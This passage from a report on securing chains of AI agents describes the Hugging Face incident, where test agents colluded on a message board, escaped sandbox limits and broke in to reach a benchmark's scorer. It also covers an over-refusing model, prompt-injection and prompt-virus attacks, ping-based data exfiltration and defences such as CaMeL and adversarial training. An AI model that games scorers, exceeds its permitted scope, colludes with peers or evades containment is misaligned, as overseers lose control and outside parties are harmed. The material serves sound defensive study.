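A weaker but more independent checker can therefore be as useful as a strong one. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong on about 11 per cent of questions and small open models on about 34 per cent. The checker formula, extended to unequal error rates, predicts that two leading models from different companies would both be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time, and a leading model paired with an open one about 4.8 per cent. However, a checker that is wrong a third of the time would also reject a lot of good work.

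Models can share preferences as well as errors. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more uniform than people's, even when the models had nothing to gain by agreeing. It distinguishes this uniformity from the kind that arises when agents benefit from matching one another.

### Whether one attack works on several models

Models that make the same mistakes on test questions may not be vulnerable to the same attacks. A text that exploits one model's peculiarities may fail on another that makes most of the same ordinary mistakes. But test questions are fixed, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works on several models.

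The experiments on prompt viruses give mixed evidence on whether attacks carry over between models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed a different text for each model. The practical mind viruses bred on Claude Haiku 4.5 also worked on GPT-5.4, a competitor's model, but failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Haiku. Attacks that rely on plausible reasons or on the agent's software may carry over more easily than texts tuned to one model, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm that.

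Even if an attack doesn't transfer between models, it is more profitable when many agents share one. The attack text for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. That is about four runs per target if 1,000 valuable agents use Luna, but about 20 if only 200 of them do, and the attacker would have to start again on other models to reach the rest. Defence benefits from the same economy of scale, because a developer can spend more on protecting a model that everybody uses.

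### When one model is safer

The best argument for using a single model is that every additional model gives an attacker another target. If five independent models each have a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9 per cent. If attacks that work on one model also tend to work on the others, that chance is lower, but using five models also provides less protection.

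The alternative models may also be less well defended. Suppose a company moves 800 of its 1,000 agents from a model with a 1 per cent risk to four others with a risk of 3 per cent each. The chance of losing at least some agents rises from 1 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the average loss rises from 10 agents to 26.

A developer can also fix a shared model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the flaw in ChatGPT's email access. But this only protects users if the fix comes in time, and the flaw in Copilot for Word left all its users exposed for months.

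Which side is right depends largely on how many agents an attacker has to defeat. If A, B and C all hold the firm's login, one leak is enough, so the risk is about 3 per cent with three independent models and 1 per cent with a single model. If the attacker has to fool both B's checker and C, the risk is still 1 per cent with a single model but 0.01 per cent with two independent ones. A firm can use both results by running every agent that holds the login on its best-defended model and the checker on a different one.

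Diversity is also better when the firm needs some agents to survive, even though sharing one model lowers the chance of any loss. A hospital that loses 200 of its 1,000 agents can probably move urgent work to the others, but losing all 1,000 would stop the work.

The same dispute exists over hiring, where no attacker is involved. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if every firm had ranked them at random. All 20 firms described the job in the same way, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because roughly the same number get jobs and those with offers have more choice.

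*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that some common objections to monoculture fail, while others have force but aren't decisive. It also warns against relying on the analogy with farming, where a disease can destroy a whole field of one crop. That caution is reasonable for hiring and lending, the paper's main examples. But the analogy seems closer for prompt viruses, which spread from one susceptible agent to the next.

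### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on exercises from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts with help from a researcher at Redwood Research.

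The attackers were close to a monoculture. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model, which it calls HPIM, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol. The agents also read the same messages and had similar tasks, so the shared model may not fully explain why all 700 misbehaved together.

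Some evidence does point to the shared model. Agents repeatedly came up with the same ideas independently. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Agents also understood very terse messages immediately. METR thinks this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing the same or similar tasks. One researcher suggested that training to cooperate with other agents could explain why they accepted one another's assignments. But METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the habit isn't unique to HPIM.

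The timing suggests that messages between agents drew more of them into the attack. Only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them confirmed a way in, after which the share quickly rose above 90 per cent. A shared model can't explain that jump by itself, because the agents ran on the same models before and after the message. Some agents also mentioned the others in their reasoning. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued partly because its "peers" were "doing it".

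Similar tasks gave the agents a common motive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an exercise that was impossible to solve as intended. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. In the same group, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned wanting to help the others.

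Many of them also wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. A monoculture can produce correlated errors like this one, but the agents had also read the same paper about ExploitGym and discussed it on the board, so agents running on several different models might have made the same mistake.

There were few Sol agents, but they allow a rough comparison with the HPIM agents, which could read the same board. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR received from a search for the board's users, or about 10 per cent, but for only about 5 per cent of the attackers. On these figures, about 29 per cent of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with 62 per cent of the HPIM agents. That would mean the model affected whether agents joined, even when they could read the same messages.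 However, METR doesn't make this comparison, and the Sol agents may have had different tasks or stopped running earlier.

METR's own analysis had a version of the checker problem. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although Sol was one of the models involved. They found that Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand but expect that some errors remain.

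Separating the explanations would require running the agents again under different conditions. Copies of HPIM could do the same exercises without a board, and agents on unrelated models could do them with a board. If the isolated copies still attacked Hugging Face in large numbers, the shared model or the task would be the more likely cause. If the agents on unrelated models joined the attack only after reading how to get in, the messages would be the more likely cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun all the models involved in such incidents, and it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR couldn't do this with HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers.

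## What defences stop and what they leave open

No single defence covers all the attacks described so far. An owner can limit what each agent may do, check who sent a message, keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, train the model to ignore injected instructions, and prepare to clean up when these measures fail. Spot checks, deposits and a mix of models can supplement any of them.

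### Permissions that can only shrink

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent holds only the permissions its task requires. In the market-report chain, each agent would hold only some of the permissions of the agent before it.

| Agent | Permissions | What an attacker could do after hijacking it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read the firm's sales figures and the statistics service, use the project folder | Leak the sales figures, falsify the report |
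| B | Read the statistics service, use the project folder | Leak or falsify the market data |
| C | Use the raw tables in the project folder | Leak or falsify those tables |

The system also has to prevent C from restoring a permission that B removed. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons, which are access tokens that carry a list of restrictions. A central server computes a code from a secret key and the number of the request. Whoever adds a restriction then uses the latest code as the key for the next one:

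*sig*₀ = HMAC(secret key, "request 123")

*sig*₁ = HMAC(*sig*₀, "statistics service and project folder only")

*sig*₂ = HMAC(*sig*₁, "raw tables only")

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A holds *sig*₀, B holds *sig*₁ and C holds *sig*₂. C can add restrictions, but it would need *sig*₁ to delete the last one already in its token. The server has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and reject an altered token.

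Agents can narrow the permissions in these tokens without contacting the server. Veski and colleagues found that this was 30 times faster than a common alternative, in which the server issues a new token at every hand-over.

Deciding which permissions a task needs is harder. If B passes all its permissions to C, the permissions haven't grown, but C still has too many. CAPMAS compares the wording of the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions and selects the closest matches. In tests with more than 3,100 possible operations, it found every permission the task needed about 90 per cent of the time. It also removed 99.5 per cent of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had by inheriting all of the user's. In the other 10 per cent or so of cases, the agent would presumably fail or have to ask for more permissions.

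The right set of permissions also depends on how the agent decides to do the job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can process records locally or through a hosted service. Using the hosted service discloses the records to another company, so permission to read them isn't enough.

Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from causing harm by combining permitted actions, such as reading the sales figures and then posting on a public website. *Bounded Agents* (Zhou and Zhang) describes a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations. But someone has to forbid each combination in advance, and the history of one session can't reveal a plan that a delegator has split among several companies.

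CAPMAS also assumes that the software around each model handles tokens correctly, even if the model makes mistakes. Its guarantees are therefore stronger when B has been hijacked than when B's owner is hostile.

### What signatures and attestation prove

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a particular key, so a stranger can't pose as A. Attestation provides similar evidence about software through a signed statement of which code is running.

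Zou and colleagues propose an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, code, operator and place of deployment. An attacker who took over the operator's servers still couldn't pass the agent off as another developer's work. A protected part of the operating system would also sign a log of the agent's actions, with each entry linked to the previous one so that later changes are detectable. However, an attacker who controlled that part of the operating system could sign false entries. The proposal doesn't include any measurements yet.

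Signatures and attestation don't prove that a message is safe. If C copies a malicious line from a web page into its tables and signs them, the signature is valid, because C did produce the tables. Attestation would also succeed, since a hijacked C runs the same code and only the text in its context has changed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, therefore argues that authentication must not automatically confer trust. A signature could even help a prompt virus spread if B checks messages from known agents less carefully.

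A valid credential also doesn't show that the user wanted the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a request loses context as one agent summarises it and another receives only part of it. By the time C calls a service, its credential may identify the software but not the firm that ordered the work. A signed record of the task and its limits at each hand-over would connect the call to that firm. But every owner would have to manage keys, and B might have to reveal suppliers it wants to keep secret.

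### A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor design, describes the original in roughly these steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools.
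3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model without tools reads it and returns a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and can block a tool call that would break a rule.

Suppose the firm asks its agent to summarise a competitor's web page and send the summary to the sales director. The page contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's login to a stranger. Only the second model reads this instruction, and it can't add a step to the program, but it can still write a false summary. If the program includes a step such as "alert the board if the competitor is cutting prices", a page that falsely reports price cuts can also trigger the alert.

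Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate tasks to one another. They applied CaMeL to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

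The first two agents followed their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its written instruction to the notification agent, whose planner treats the orchestrator's words as a trusted request. The notification agent added the email to its plan and sent the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with one untrusted source of data.

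The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool, and the receiving planner never sees the data. Each set-up was tested with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
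| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The stronger models had little room to improve in this test. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks rather than immunity to attackers who adapt.

The agents also became less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. If the statistics service replies that the figures have moved to another table, an ordinary agent opens that table, but a CaMeL agent does so only if its plan allowed for the move.

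Multi-CaMeL covers hierarchies of agents but not yet shared memory or conversations between equals, through which many prompt viruses spread. Zha and Wang's file defence addresses part of that gap. The interpreter can also fail to track some indirect influences, such as when untrusted data decides whether a line of the program runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a formal model in which changes to untrusted data provably can't affect any trusted value.

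All these designs take the delegator's request as trusted, so they give C no protection against a malicious order from B.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also train a model to resist injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, alongside several defending models. In each round, the attacker can change one part of what a defender reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker earns a reward if its attack works. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and still finishes its task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

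In scenarios from a public contest, GPT-Red's attacks on the older GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the contest scenarios | about 3.8% |
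| Strong attacks and types of task withheld from training | 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the test |

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the 3.8 per cent figure and attributes it to "stronger" injections. This figure appears to match a result that Wallace and colleagues give as below 4 per cent. The 0.05 per cent figure is less relevant to delegation, where most malicious text comes from web pages, files and other agents.

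Even low attack success rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | At least one success at 0.05% | At least one success at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

Real attack attempts aren't independent, because the same text may always fail on one task and always work on another. An attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it. However, most attackers have nothing like GPT-Red, which OpenAI doesn't release, and the tests left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products.

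The training also has gaps that matter for prompt viruses. GPT-Red could not change privileged files such as an agent's standing instructions, so the scores are weak evidence about an agent whose instruction file is already infected. It was also trained less on long conversations, which the attacker in *AgentWorm* used to weaken its targets' resistance. A short warning in the agent's instructions, like the one that stopped most mind viruses, might help there with little downside.

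OpenAI ran these tests itself, but there are also two independent tests. One is a large public competition, described by the American standards agency NIST, in which people attacked agents built on leading models. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against every leading model tested, but the results date from March 2026, before GPT-5.6. The other is their own test, in which GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. Since GPT-Red can break GPT-5.5, a perfect score against fixed attacks is poor evidence of how a model would fare against attacks that adapt.

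GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI reports no loss of ability and no increase in needless refusals. Safety training can still make models too cautious. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that it recognised a security benchmark.

### Cleaning up along the chain

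If a web page hijacks B, A has to deal with both B and everything B has passed on. In *AgentCap* (2026), every attempt to use a permission triggers a fresh check that each hand-over behind it is still valid. So once A cancels B's permission, C's next attempt to use the permission it got from B will fail.

C may also be doing honest work for somebody else. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid chain of permissions leads to it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent holds from the part it may currently use. A could then restrict C while investigating, without cancelling C's permissions.

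Revocation has no effect on what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent may continue after its delegator changes the plan, and that stored results can outlast the permission to read the source. A message waiting in a queue may also go out later. For a prompt virus, a thorough clean-up of B might therefore take this order:

1. Suspend B and any agents it started, and hold their outgoing messages.
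2. Cancel the permissions B held or passed on, and replace every password it could read.
3. Move B's persistent files to a place where people can examine them but no agent will load them.
4. Use message and file records to find every carrier of the virus and every agent that read one.
5. Delete or isolate the carriers, restore B's files from before the infection, and only then restart the agents.

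The fourth step, finding every copy of the virus, is the hardest. Suppose the virus has left 12 copies in emails, reports and memory files, and a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require about a 99.6 per cent chance of finding each copy. A missed copy in a forgotten archive may never matter, but one in next week's report template could restart the infection. A search for the exact text would also miss any copy that an agent has reworded.

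Other operators need to know how the virus arrived, which software it affects and what it does. A warning that includes the virus's text could infect agents that read it. An operator could instead send a digital fingerprint of the text, though a fingerprint matches only exact copies. Human investigators may need the full prompt, sent over a channel that no agent monitors.

A fast response also has a price, because every false alarm interrupts honest work.

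### Whether injection can become rare or only contained

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that builders should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforce security outside it. Its main evidence is that attackers repeatedly defeated learned defences in image recognition and have continued to do so with language models. The paper also examines 11 real attacks on agents and finds that each violated at least one established security principle.

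One of those attacks shows how hard containment is. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An injection could therefore send out a stolen key by hiding it in the address that ping looked up. In the Hugging Face incident, a larger example, the agents' sandboxes blocked direct internet access, but a shared service for software packages let them exchange messages and reach the internet indirectly. OpenAI had also switched off some of the models' own safeguards for the tests.

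The paper attributes that failure to the implementation, not the idea of containment. This is reasonable, but a defender can say the same after any escape, so it offers little reassurance about the next one. Containment also requires precise rules, and software can't apply "don't share sensitive data" until somebody defines "sensitive". If a language model writes the rules, the software will enforce any mistakes in them.

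The case for training is that failure rates have fallen with each recent OpenAI model, and a low enough rate can stop an infection from spreading. In the earlier email example, a 10 per cent chance of uptake gave a reproduction number of 2. At 3.8 per cent, the reproduction number would be 0.76 and the infection would die out. But the same rate gives a firm little protection against an attacker willing to try a thousand times to get its login.

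Both claims can therefore be true. Training reduces the number of successful attacks, and containment limits the harm from those that remain. They conflict over whether an agent may read strangers' text, hold secrets and send messages without approval. On current evidence it should not, at least where a single leak would be serious. The best reason to change that answer would be if outside testers ran adaptive attacks for months, using methods absent from training, and almost none succeeded. GPT-5.6's results on the withheld attacks are still far from that. With better models, containment may reduce usefulness less, since the strongest models lost the least usefulness under CaMeL.

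### Where the defences leave gaps

The defences above work best against outsiders and hijacked agents. If C's owner wants false tables, C can produce them while holding the correct permissions, signing its work and following its plan exactly. Training doesn't help either, because the owner chooses the model and its instructions. B has to rely on spot checks, deposits or a second source.

These defences also fail to stop harm that is visible only when several agents' tasks are viewed together. For example, if a firm splits a request for a competitor's staff addresses among several agents, every permission and signature can be genuine, and no agent has to disobey its user.

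| Attack | Narrow permissions | Signatures and attestation | Fixed plan | Training | Clean-up | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a page or file | Limit damage | No effect | Blocks unplanned actions | Makes success rarer | Limits damage | False content in the answer |
| Prompt virus | Limit damage | Help tracing | Blocks it in hierarchies | Slows spread | Ends it if no carrier remains | Shared files and open conversations |
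| Forged message | Limit damage | Stop it | No effect | Little effect | Limits damage | Genuine messages from hijacked agents |
| Access beyond the delegatee's permissions | Stop it | Help tracing | Little effect | Little effect | Limits damage | Flaws in the enforcing software |
| Sabotage or theft by an authorised agent | Limit access | Help tracing | No effect | No effect | Prevents repeats | Largely uncovered: misuse of what the task requires |
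| Harmful order from an authorised delegator | Limit means | Help tracing | No effect | Leads to some refusals | Prevents repeats | Orders that look harmless |
| Harm visible only in combination | Block listed combinations | Help tracing | No effect | Little effect | Prevents repeats | Largely uncovered: parts split among several owners |
| False identities and price-fixing | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Little effect | Prevents repeats | Many identities for one owner, silent coordination |
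| Flaw shared by many agents | Limit damage | No effect | Blocks unplanned actions | Repairs known flaws | Limits damage | Errors that nobody has noticed |
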